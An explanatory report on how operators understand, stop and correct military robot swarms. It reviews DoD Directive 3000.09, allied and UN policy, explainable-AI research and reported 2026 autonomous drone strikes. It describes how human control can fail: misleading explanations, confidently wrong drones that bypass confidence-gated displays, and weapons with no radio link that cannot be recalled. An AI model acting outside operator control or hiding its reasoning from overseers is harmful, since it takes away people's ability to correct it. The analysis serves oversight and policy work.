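# Operator Understanding and Correction of Military Robot Swarms: What Policy Requires, What Concept Explanations Provide and What Reviewers Must Verify

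## Robot swarms, their operators and the problem of correcting them

A robot swarm is a team of robots that coordinate among themselves and take direction as a group. The operator is the person who directs or supervises them during a mission. Armed forces want swarms largely because they let a few people run many machines. But the operator gives only a handful of commands, and the robots' software determines everything else, sometimes wrongly. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. With a swarm, that depends on whether the operator can tell what the robots are doing and why, and can change it in time to matter.

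### What makes a team of robots a swarm

Six ordinary remotely piloted drones have six pilots. Each pilot watches one drone's camera and chooses its path, so if a drone goes the wrong way, its pilot sent it there and can explain why.

Each robot in a swarm acts on what its own sensors detect and what its neighbours transmit, and nobody chooses its individual path. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes decentralised swarms that need no central controller. No single robot has complete information, and the operator's screen may not show it either.

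A robot's control policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. Engineers can write one by hand, but they often train a neural network by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that favours actions earning a numerical reward. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained one control policy for a whole team and ran it separately on each robot's own observations. Six robots running the same policy can easily all make the same mistake, which six human pilots would rarely do. Zabounidis and colleagues also warn that the errors of individual robots compound across a team.

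A swarm may also behave in ways that no individual robot's program specifies. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) point out in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* that a swarm's collective behaviour is not necessarily the sum of what its robots do individually. An invented case shows how this can go wrong.

Six unarmed drones are searching a flooded valley for stranded people. A river divides the valley into a west side and an east side. A rescue team is also searching on foot, but it has no radio link to the drones, so their control policy has to infer from camera images which side the team is taking and then search the other. The engineers trained the policy on simulated valleys with dry roads, where a team that sets off westward stays in the west. This time, the team walks west only to reach the last standing bridge, then crosses it and goes up the east side. All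 six drones register "moving west" and search the east, spacing themselves to avoid overlap, so nobody searches the west. No drone was programmed to leave the west unsearched. This happens because all six make the same error, and the spacing rule, working as intended, only spreads them out across the east.

People disagree about how much coordination a group of robots needs to count as a swarm. Naiseh and colleagues exclude multi-robot systems with explicit goals whose members carry out individual and group plans, which would exclude a good deal of military equipment. Artem Veselov, writing in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), requires coordination after launch. By his standard, a hundred drones sent off together on preset routes are a large salvo, while a hundred that exchange information and redistribute targets after losses are much closer to a swarm. He also describes a middle case,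 drones that follow synchronised plans without ever communicating, which can look the same from the ground. The difference would matter to an operator, because if the drones carry no communication link, nobody can correct them after launch.

### From stopping the swarm to correcting a belief

An intervention is any operator action that changes what the robots are doing. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, list four usual forms: making a new plan, overriding a decision, reverting permissions and taking temporary control. They study the "human on the loop", a supervisor who steps in when needed while the machines make and carry out their own decisions. Some interventions are finer-grained than others, and these require the operator to know more.

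The coarsest correction is to stop the swarm. To do this, the operator of the search drones needs to know only that something is wrong and that stopping is safe. The operator has to check that it is safe, since a drone hovering over floodwater uses up its battery and may have nowhere to land. Stopping also interrupts the search for people.

The operator needs to know a little more to change the goal or the area. Suppose the operator sees that the west side is empty and draws a box around it. This requires a reliable map of what the drones have covered, but not an understanding of why they avoided the west. Participants in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* gave roughly this sort of command on a tablet, marking grid cells for the robots to avoid and swiping to guide the robots in a neighbourhood. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) notes that a few commands to the whole swarm,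 such as a target position, are enough to control a large number of robots, but they don't give the operator fine control over individual ones. In the valley, such a command also leaves the drones' misreading uncorrected. They fly west, still register the foot team as being there, and may crowd into whatever corner of the box looks unoccupied.

Alternatively, the operator can reassign one robot, sending drone 4 west without redirecting the others. The operator then needs to know drone 4's position, battery and current task, and how the other five will respond, which will probably be to spread out and fill its place. Once the operator releases drone 4, its control policy will send it back east for the same reason as before. *Human-guided Swarms* (2024) argues that a supervisor should be able to partly revoke a swarm's collective behaviour, because the same interactions that give good coverage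 can keep the drones from concentrating on one object of interest.

The most fine-grained intervention is to correct a "belief", a convenient word for a value that the software has computed about the world and acts on. The operator changes the foot team's direction from "moving west" to "moving east", and the six drones rearrange themselves without another command. The operator must know what value the drones hold, that it is false, what the true value is, that the drones' actions depend on it, and how many drones have the same error. Evidence about the foot team must come from a source other than the drones' own conclusion, such as the raw video or a phone call. If the original value had been correct, the same change would have sent all six drones to the wrong side.

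All of this takes attention, which runs out quickly. In a design exercise by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 26 students from a class on drone software watched recordings of simulated search missions in which several drones changed their behaviour and explained why. Of these students, 83 percent could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events. They were not trained operators, and the display was an early version that the researchers then redesigned. Still, the students were familiar with drone operations and only had to watch.

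### Explaining an action, a robot or the group

Explanations are the obvious remedy, but the word covers several different things.

An explanation of one action, which explainable AI research calls a local explanation, gives the reason for a single choice. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang built theirs from an event, an action and a reason. For example, a drone detects mist and flies lower and slower to see better. In the valley, a local explanation might be "drone 3 turned east because the foot team is moving west". A global explanation describes a robot's general behaviour by giving the rule behind many such choices, such as "each drone searches whichever side it estimates the foot team is not taking". An explanation of the group's behaviour has to account for a pattern across robots, such as all six drones going east because they all estimate that the foot team is moving west, which leaves the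 west without coverage.

The three explanations are not equally useful in the valley. The general rule that every drone acts on what it believes stays true throughout the failure, but it does not show that the belief is wrong. The explanation of drone 3's turn includes the false belief, so an operator who happens to know where the foot team went can catch the error. Only the group explanation shows whether other drones share that error, which determines whether to fix one robot or the whole robot team.

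Swarm specialists seem to want the group explanation most. Naiseh and colleagues gave 26 of them a story about drones searching for hurricane survivors, in which the swarm suddenly stopped on its way or failed to find all the casualties. They asked the specialists how they would explain the failure and what questions they would ask to debug it. Agreement among the robots was the most frequent theme, with 24 mentions in the explanations and 18 in the questions. One respondent asked, "How many robots detected the casualties?" Path planning came next, with 22 and 14. The respondents were mostly researchers and doctoral students answering a questionnaire about an imaginary mission, so the counts indicate what experts think to ask but do not measure what an operator could use under pressure.

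### Concepts, and explanations that mislead

A trained neural network normally contains long lists of numbers with no labels such as "foot team moving west", so nobody can find a misreading of the situation in them or correct it. A concept is a feature of the situation that a person can name and check, such as "there is an obstacle ahead" or "an opponent is within range". In a concept-based control policy, the network must first predict the values of a set of concepts and then choose its action from them. An operator can inspect the predicted values and overwrite a wrong one.

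Zabounidis and colleagues tested this on a game of tag in which one team of robots defends a goal against another. One of their concepts, Strategy, records whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random, which is close to what the search drones need to know about the foot team. With two robots a side, the version of their control policy that relied on concepts alone got Strategy wrong 7 percent of the time in simulation and 53 percent of the time on physical robots. Random guessing among three equally likely answers would be wrong about 67 percent of the time. It is therefore plausible that one team would misread which way another is moving.

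Concepts make explanations easier to read but don't make them true. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang deliberately included a drone that mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. The explanation "Tracking because I detected a person" is clear and accurately describes what the software did, but there was no person, and correcting the mistaken detection would fix the behaviour.

It is worse when the explanation is wrong about the software itself. Suppose the display gives "foot team moving west" as the reason for drone 3's turn, but drone 3 turned because of a pattern in the image that no concept covers. The operator changes the value to "east" and drone 3 carries on as before. The two cases look identical on the screen until somebody tries the correction.

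Plausibility and clarity are not evidence that an explanation of a swarm's behavior is correct. When specialists explained why an imaginary swarm had stopped, one said that the drones were charging their batteries according to plan, and another said that the swarm had probably not stopped at all and was just avoiding obstacles.

An explanation can also be true without helping the operator correct the swarm. "The drones went east because that choice earned the most reward in training" may be true, but it gives the operator nothing to change. "They are 200 metres apart because they avoid overlapping" is also true, but it describes behaviour that needs no correction. In other cases the explanation names the actual cause, such as a control policy trained without flooded roads, but the interface gives the operator no way to change it. A correct account of the misreading that arrives when the batteries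 are empty is useful only for the mission report.

Choosing which explanations to show carries its own risk. To reduce the overload on their students, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang changed the display to show a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border marked the drone as acting on its own. This is sensible if drones are less confident when they are wrong. But if six drones were confidently wrong about the foot team, the operator would see only the coloured borders, with no explanation of the drones' decisions.

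### Reported combat use up to late 2026

The United States defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Such a weapon need not belong to a swarm, though news reports often conflate the two. Most of the evidence comes from armies at war or companies selling a product, so the source of each claim matters.

Israeli military officials told local media in 2021 that the military had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished as *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*. The Israeli military appears not to have discussed swarming since and declined to comment to the Journal.

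The article was mainly about Ukraine, and Cherevko (2025) summarised it on 3 September 2025 in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. A senior Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight. The company's chief executive gave the figure of 25 drones in testing. The officer said that in a typical mission the operator sets a target zone and gives the command to engage once the drones spot an enemy position, and the drones then decide when to release the bombs and which of them will do so. Swarmer said that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. The two accounts are consistent only if pulling the trigger means giving the earlier command, which the operator does before anyone has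 seen the target. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the newspaper that the operations fell short of what many would consider a full swarm.

The evidence that autonomous drones have killed soldiers is weaker. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (ntv, 2026), published by the German broadcaster on 12 June 2026, attributes the claim to a Ukrainian arms manufacturer describing a test near Bakhmut, and its headline says only that AI has reportedly killed soldiers. The opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the event as fact, saying that a group of ten drones killed at least two combatants about two years earlier. It quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy on how the drones chose their targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

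There is more physical evidence for an attack on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The *New York Times* reported on 24 August that the drone responsible was fully autonomous. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, relayed the finding the same day, writing that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian experts said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. The claim that the minicomputer made the final choice of target is an inference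 from these findings. The *Times*'s reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

If the investigators are right, this was an autonomous weapon but hardly a swarm, because the drones transmitted nothing and so could not have coordinated by radio. It would also have been impossible to call them off by radio after launch. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says the country is testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

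Ukrainian military officials maintain in Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) that people still make the decisions on lethal force, though developers in the same article warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) concluded in August, partly from interviews with American and Ukrainian service members, that drone autonomy still needs significant pilot involvement. Also that month, Militarnyi published Veselov's judgement that neither Russia nor Ukraine had reached true swarming at scale.

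Group control of cargo drones is further along, at least by the government's account. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) announced on 6 November that one battalion had doubled its deliveries within a month. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes for all the drones and keeps them from colliding. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

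## What policy and doctrine require of operators and designers

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023. Because it is an internal order, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The directive is fairly specific about switching a weapon off, less specific about understanding one, and contains almost nothing about correcting one in the middle of a mission.

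### What people must understand

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the general duty. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. A separate paragraph requires the people who use the weapons to do so with care. Because the design rule covers commanders as well as operators, much of the judgment may take place in a headquarters before launch.

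The clause closest to explainable AI is 1.2.a.(2)(c), which had no counterpart in the 2012 text. It requires designers to choose appropriate technology and data for the weapon, and both must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The directive does not define "relevant personnel", who could be test engineers, military lawyers or accident investigators. Because the technology must be explainable *by* these people, someone in the department must be able to explain how it works, but the weapon need not explain itself to its operator. A contractor's engineer with good documentation might meet this requirement for a swarm whose display gives no reasons. The paragraph also ties the requirement to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a more dangerous weapon must be more transparent, auditable and explainable.

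Clause 1.2.a.(3) covers operators, and the word "appropriate" does not qualify its requirements. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. However, the clause only requires that operators can understand the interface. A display that reads "drone 3 turning east to search sector 5" fits the clause's example but doesn't explain why drone 3 is going there.

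Whether operators must be shown a drone's beliefs then depends on what counts as "system status". Battery level, position and mode surely count. It is less clear whether a belief does, such as the value "foot team moving west" that misled the search drones in the flooded valley. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, part of an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the directive's glossary, which defines an "operating state" as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. A drone's estimate of where the foot team is heading is certainly a variable. However, the directive uses that term in its testing section, for software changes after the first operational tests. A reviewer who wants beliefs on the screen can cite the glossary, but a contractor can reply, probably with the stronger argument, that the definition is for testers.

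The strongest demand for operator understanding is in the training provisions. Under paragraph 2.9.b.(8), the armed services must use training, tactics and doctrine to make sure that commanders and operators understand how a system's autonomy works, what it can do and where it falls short in realistic conditions, including enemy action. Such understanding amounts to a global explanation, the general rule behind a robot's choices. If the directive had covered the search drones in the valley, their operator would have learned the search rule in training, and perhaps that the engineers never trained the drones on flooded roads, but not that all six drones were wrong that afternoon.

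Section 3 comes closest to setting a requirement for group behaviour, obliging testers to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Six drones leaving half a valley unsearched would be an example of such behaviour. Section 3 requires only the analysis, however, and no clause requires the display to warn the operator when the same pattern appears in the field.

Paragraph 1.2.f incorporates the department's AI ethical principles, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020, but these add little for the operator. The "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with auditable data sources and documentation. The principle again does not specify who these personnel are, and most of what they must understand is how engineers built the system.

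### Stopping, asking and correcting

The directive requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) requires it to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

A swarm might be ordered to destroy a radar within 20 minutes and inside a set area. If the drones are still two minutes away at minute 19, they must turn back or ask for more time. If jamming has cut the radio link, they can only turn back. The drones that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antennas for contact with an operator, so a weapon of that design could comply only by abandoning its attack if it ran out of time.

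The clause works only if the weapon detects that it has gone outside its limits, which is a serious weakness for swarms. A drone that has misjudged its position, or mistaken a tractor for a radar truck, computes that it is within its limits, so it will not stop or ask the operator for input. The clause is therefore least likely to catch failures caused by false beliefs. The directive also does not settle how the limits apply to a group. If one drone of six leaves the permitted area, "the system" that must stop could be that drone or the whole swarm.

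The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It does not specify that a person must have this ability. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that drafted the principles in 2019, had proposed "human or automated" disengagement. The final text dropped those words but did not rule out automated disengagement, so a contractor could argue that a swarm is governable because an onboard monitor can shut a drone down.

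In the flooded valley example, the operator could intervene by stopping the swarm, redrawing its area, reassigning one robot or correcting a belief. The directive plainly requires only the first. It requires procedures for the operator to deactivate "functions", in the plural, which might mean switching off target recognition while the drones keep flying. This gives the operator finer control than a single off switch, but it doesn't change the drones' beliefs.

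The directive assigns correction in a fuller sense to engineers. Section 3 requires tests to confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data, and reviewers look for evidence before fielding that this allows timely correction of unintended behaviour. In the valley, the engineers would collect images of flooded roads, retrain the control policy and load it onto the drones. This would help the next search, but the directive does not require anyone to give the operator a way to fix the current one.

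### What the directive does not require

The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. It sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons, which by definition need no such approval. Some of these weapons must pass an extra review by senior officials, but the directive does not ban any kind of weapon. Lawfare described the belief that it does as a widespread misperception, inside the Pentagon as well as outside. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters on the day of its release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

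An autonomous weapon also need not be operator-supervised. The glossary treats operator-supervised weapons as one type of autonomous weapon, in which operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition is useful to a reviewer because it sets a time limit, so an abort button that takes effect after the bombs have fallen would not qualify. But a designer can leave out supervision and submit the weapon for review as an unsupervised one.

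This is in some tension with the clause on deactivation, which covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, because a swarm with no radio link cannot receive a command to deactivate after launch. The most likely reading is that the clause requires clear procedures for whatever controls a weapon has, which for some weapons all come before launch. On this reading, the clause does not guarantee that an operator can stop a swarm in flight.

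The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover the valley's search drones or a swarm of scouts that only takes pictures. The AI ethical principles still apply to them, because the department adopted those principles for all its uses of AI.

The exclusion is a problem when unarmed robots find targets for armed ones. If ten scout drones misidentify a bus and pass its coordinates to two armed drones, the error begins in machines that the directive, read narrowly, does not cover. A reviewer can argue that the scouts and the armed drones form a single weapon system, but the text does not clearly require that reading. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, favours treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, and accepts that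 this would require a new definition.

### A named formation and a type of vehicle

Whether a swarm counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target, so the same drones can be classified differently under different orders. Suppose twelve armed drones are flying towards a road junction where a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed six enemy tanks. The drones can recognise tanks, divide them among themselves and attack without help.

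| Order to the drones | Who selects the target | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack the tank nearest the bridge in the photograph | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack the six tanks at the junction | The operator, as a group | Semi-autonomous |
| Find tanks, propose them and wait for approval | The operator, from the drones' proposals | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack any tank of this model within ten kilometres | The drones | Autonomous |
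| The same, with an operator who can abort in time | The drones | Autonomous and operator-supervised |

Drones ordered to attack the six tanks can work out which drone attacks which tank and still count as semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target, provided that the operator decides which targets or "specific target groups" to engage. The glossary lists a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of such a group.

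The order to attack any tank of one model fails this test because the glossary excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" from the meaning of a specific target group. The ten-kilometre limit doesn't change this, since it restricts where the drones may search but doesn't identify a particular tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats this exclusion as only implied by the examples, but the glossary states it explicitly.

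If the swarm has a mode for each kind of order, the directive treats it as an autonomous weapon for approval. However, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do, and that depends partly on how its documentation describes it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently find and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. A weapon capable of operating autonomously would then count as semi-autonomous because of how its users operate it.

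Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. Just Security considers it uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

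It should matter whether the drones can identify these as the same tanks the operator selected. If one drone has kept all six on camera since the photograph, the operator's selection still refers to those six vehicles, however far apart they are. But if the drones arrive late and find four tanks in a wood, they can identify them only by model and location. Attacking on that basis would in effect follow an order to attack any tank of a type, which the operator never gave.

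The directive counts "fire and forget" munitions, which find their target after launch, as semi-autonomous if the tactics for using them maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile with a short flight and a narrow field of view could plausibly meet this condition. Twelve drones that search a district for scattered vehicles would fit this condition poorly, though a contractor might still appeal to it.

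Under the duty to stop or ask, drones that cannot establish that a tank belongs to the selected formation should break off or ask for more input, because they arguably cannot complete the engagement as the operator intended. This is an interpretation of the text, not a Pentagon ruling. It implies that the operator would need to see, for each tank, whether the swarm has classified it as one of the original six and on what evidence, but no clause in the directive requires a display to show this.

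### The dispute over "appropriate"

The United States deliberately left the central phrase open. In 2016, according to Just Security, its mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment. The United States expanded on this in a 2018 white paper submitted to the UN's experts on autonomous weapons, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon, and that computers perform some functions better than people do.

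The argument is strong. A ship attacked by a salvo of missiles may have seconds to respond, and it could be sunk if a person had to approve each interception. Planners of a strike on a building in a town may have days, and the same rule would be far too lenient for them if one glance at a screen counted as approval.

The white paper also explains why American policy refers to judgment and not control. An operator could have full control of a weapon and still exercise very little judgment by reflexively pressing the button whenever the machine recommends a strike. This has a perhaps unintended consequence for swarms. If pressing a button without knowing what it does is not judgment, then judgment requires information about what the swarm has detected and what it is about to do. In this respect, the official argument for flexibility supports operator understanding better than the directive's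 own clauses do.

But the case for a variable standard does not settle who sets the level of judgment for a given weapon, or how. Just Security lists factors that would matter, including the weapon's function, the time available, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. The directive has no such list for setting the level of judgment, and no minimum. Two reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same swarm without contradicting the directive.

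Human Rights Watch (2023) raised a similar objection. It credited the Pentagon with being serious about having a policy but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns. It also objected that the directive never defines its central phrase, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what the main safeguard means.

Defenders of the directive argue that its subparagraphs give the phrase some content, since an interface that trained operators cannot understand would fail the policy whatever "appropriate" means. They also argue that the usual alternative, "meaningful human control", is no clearer, and Just Security calls the two phrases equally ambiguous.

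The second reply shows only that both phrases need work. The first is sound but incomplete, because the subparagraphs list the kinds of things an operator must have without specifying how much of each. They do not establish how many of a swarm's mistaken beliefs an operator should be able to notice, or how quickly. Human Rights Watch is right on that point. The 2023 text directs the department's research chief and its chief AI officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice, which suggests that its drafters recognised part of the problem.

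### Britain, NATO and Australia

American allies use similar phrases, and The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, compares several of them. Joint Service Publication 936, the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rulebook on AI, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight and control both imply some power to intervene, but neither phrase specifies when or how.

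A separate principle in the same British policy requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. An output is what the system produced on a particular occasion, such as drone 3's conclusion that the foot team was moving west. The American "traceable" principle instead covers technology, development and methods, which a person can study in advance. British policy therefore comes closer to requiring an explanation of a single decision, although here too it is unclear whether "relevant individuals" includes the operator.

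NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, closely following the first of the American ethical principles. This establishes who answers for a weapon but does not require understanding or a means of intervention. Two other NATO principles cover these by calling for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like US policy, NATO's principles are general and do not address correcting a system that keeps running.

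In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described a "system of control" that begins with law and design, continues through testing, training and rules of engagement, and ends with evaluation after use. It addresses operators' understanding mainly through training and certification. An operator's ability to intervene during a mission is one control among many, and a weapon could lack it if the earlier controls were strong enough. For a swarm, this means trusting that the people who set the limits before launch foresaw what the robots would encounter.

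### The United Nations talks

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025 includes a warning that no part of the draft has consensus until all of it does. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The American definition does not include the word "identify".

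The draft's standard for the human role is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgment", which the United States prefers, with "control", which many other states demand, and it implies a power to intervene more clearly than "judgment" does. Provision for operator understanding was less secure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that some participants in consultations before the March 2026 session complained that the new text omitted wording they had previously agreed on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems and on any that do not allow for meaningful human control or the draft's own standard. A swarm whose operator could stop it but not anticipate what it would do might satisfy a text without the omitted wording but fail one that included it.

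The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. By then, more than 70 states had accepted the group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations, by Automated Decision Research's count in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a rule that lets any state block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported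 a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The compromise gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports this wording in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* and writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. For now, an officer reviewing a swarm must rely on the existing law of war and national policy, with no treaty clause on what the operator must understand or be able to stop.

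### Changes in American policy during 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July, and the January 2023 text remains the latest version whose wording is certain. Anyone reviewing a swarm should check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer version before relying on a paragraph number, and should record which version they applied, since the text may now change every year.

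The memorandum gives some indication of how the duty might shift. It requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the updated directive must be consistent with that policy. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This is broader than anything the 2023 directive requires during a mission. Corrective action would include both deactivating the search drones and changing "moving west" to "moving east".

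The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Engineers could do this during training, and an operator could do it in the field by correcting one of the system's beliefs. The memorandum does not require the operator to have either ability.

The memorandum covers understanding less fully than the directive does. It does not contain the words "explainable", "transparent", "traceable" or "human judgment". A person can monitor operations and outcomes without learning the reasons behind them. If the Pentagon modelled its update closely on the memorandum, the new directive could strengthen the power to correct a swarm while weakening the requirement that anyone understand it. That would be a problem, because an operator who corrects a belief without good grounds may send every drone the wrong way. But the memorandum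 does not order the Pentagon to delete the directive's existing clauses, and an update could keep them all.

Another provision limits how engineers can correct a swarm. No commercial entity may be able to materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor that finds a fault in a swarm's control policy therefore needs approval before releasing a fix that materially changes the system. This slows corrections but protects operators from a swarm whose behaviour changes without warning.

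Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. The new terms do not alter paragraph 1.2.a, so a swarm's interface must still be understandable to trained operators. However, a supplier can no longer keep such a contract while refusing uses that it considers too hard to supervise.

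Congress may put part of the duty into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly in the annual defense authorization bill would reserve authority over lethal force for humans. If enacted, it would bind the Pentagon regardless of later changes to the directive. But a commander can have full legal authority over a swarm, and full responsibility for it, without understanding it well enough to tell that all its drones are making the same mistake.

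## What explainable AI programs promised and what they measured

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked for proposals for AI that could explain itself more than six years before the 2023 directive required weapon technology to be explainable. Its Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. Researchers in the program and at the Army Research Laboratory tested explanations on thousands of people, mainly measuring whether they could predict a machine's behaviour, work better with it and trust it to the right degree. Measuring whether people could correct the machine was a minor, optional part of DARPA's plan.

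### DARPA's six questions

David Gunning, who managed the program, presented it to prospective bidders in August 2016. He argued that machine learning had become powerful but opaque and left users with six questions. The first five were about why a system acts as it does, why it doesn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. The sixth was "How do I correct an error?" In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) set the goal that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" means that a good explanation of a bad system should lower the user's trust.

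According to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit, the program had three technical areas: developing explainable models and the interfaces that present their explanations, studying the psychology of explanation, and evaluating the results. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth worked on the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes three ways to make a model explainable. Engineers can alter a neural network so that it learns features people recognise, use a type of model whose structure is easier to read, or experiment on an opaque model from outside and infer a simpler approximation. The last approach works on almost any model, but the approximation may differ from the original in the case the user is asking about.

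Some teams worked with concepts. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to features such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could explain that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Charles River Analytics looked for human concepts inside a trained network, then added and removed them to see which affected its behaviour. The second step matters for correction because changing a concept can't correct behaviour that the concept doesn't affect.

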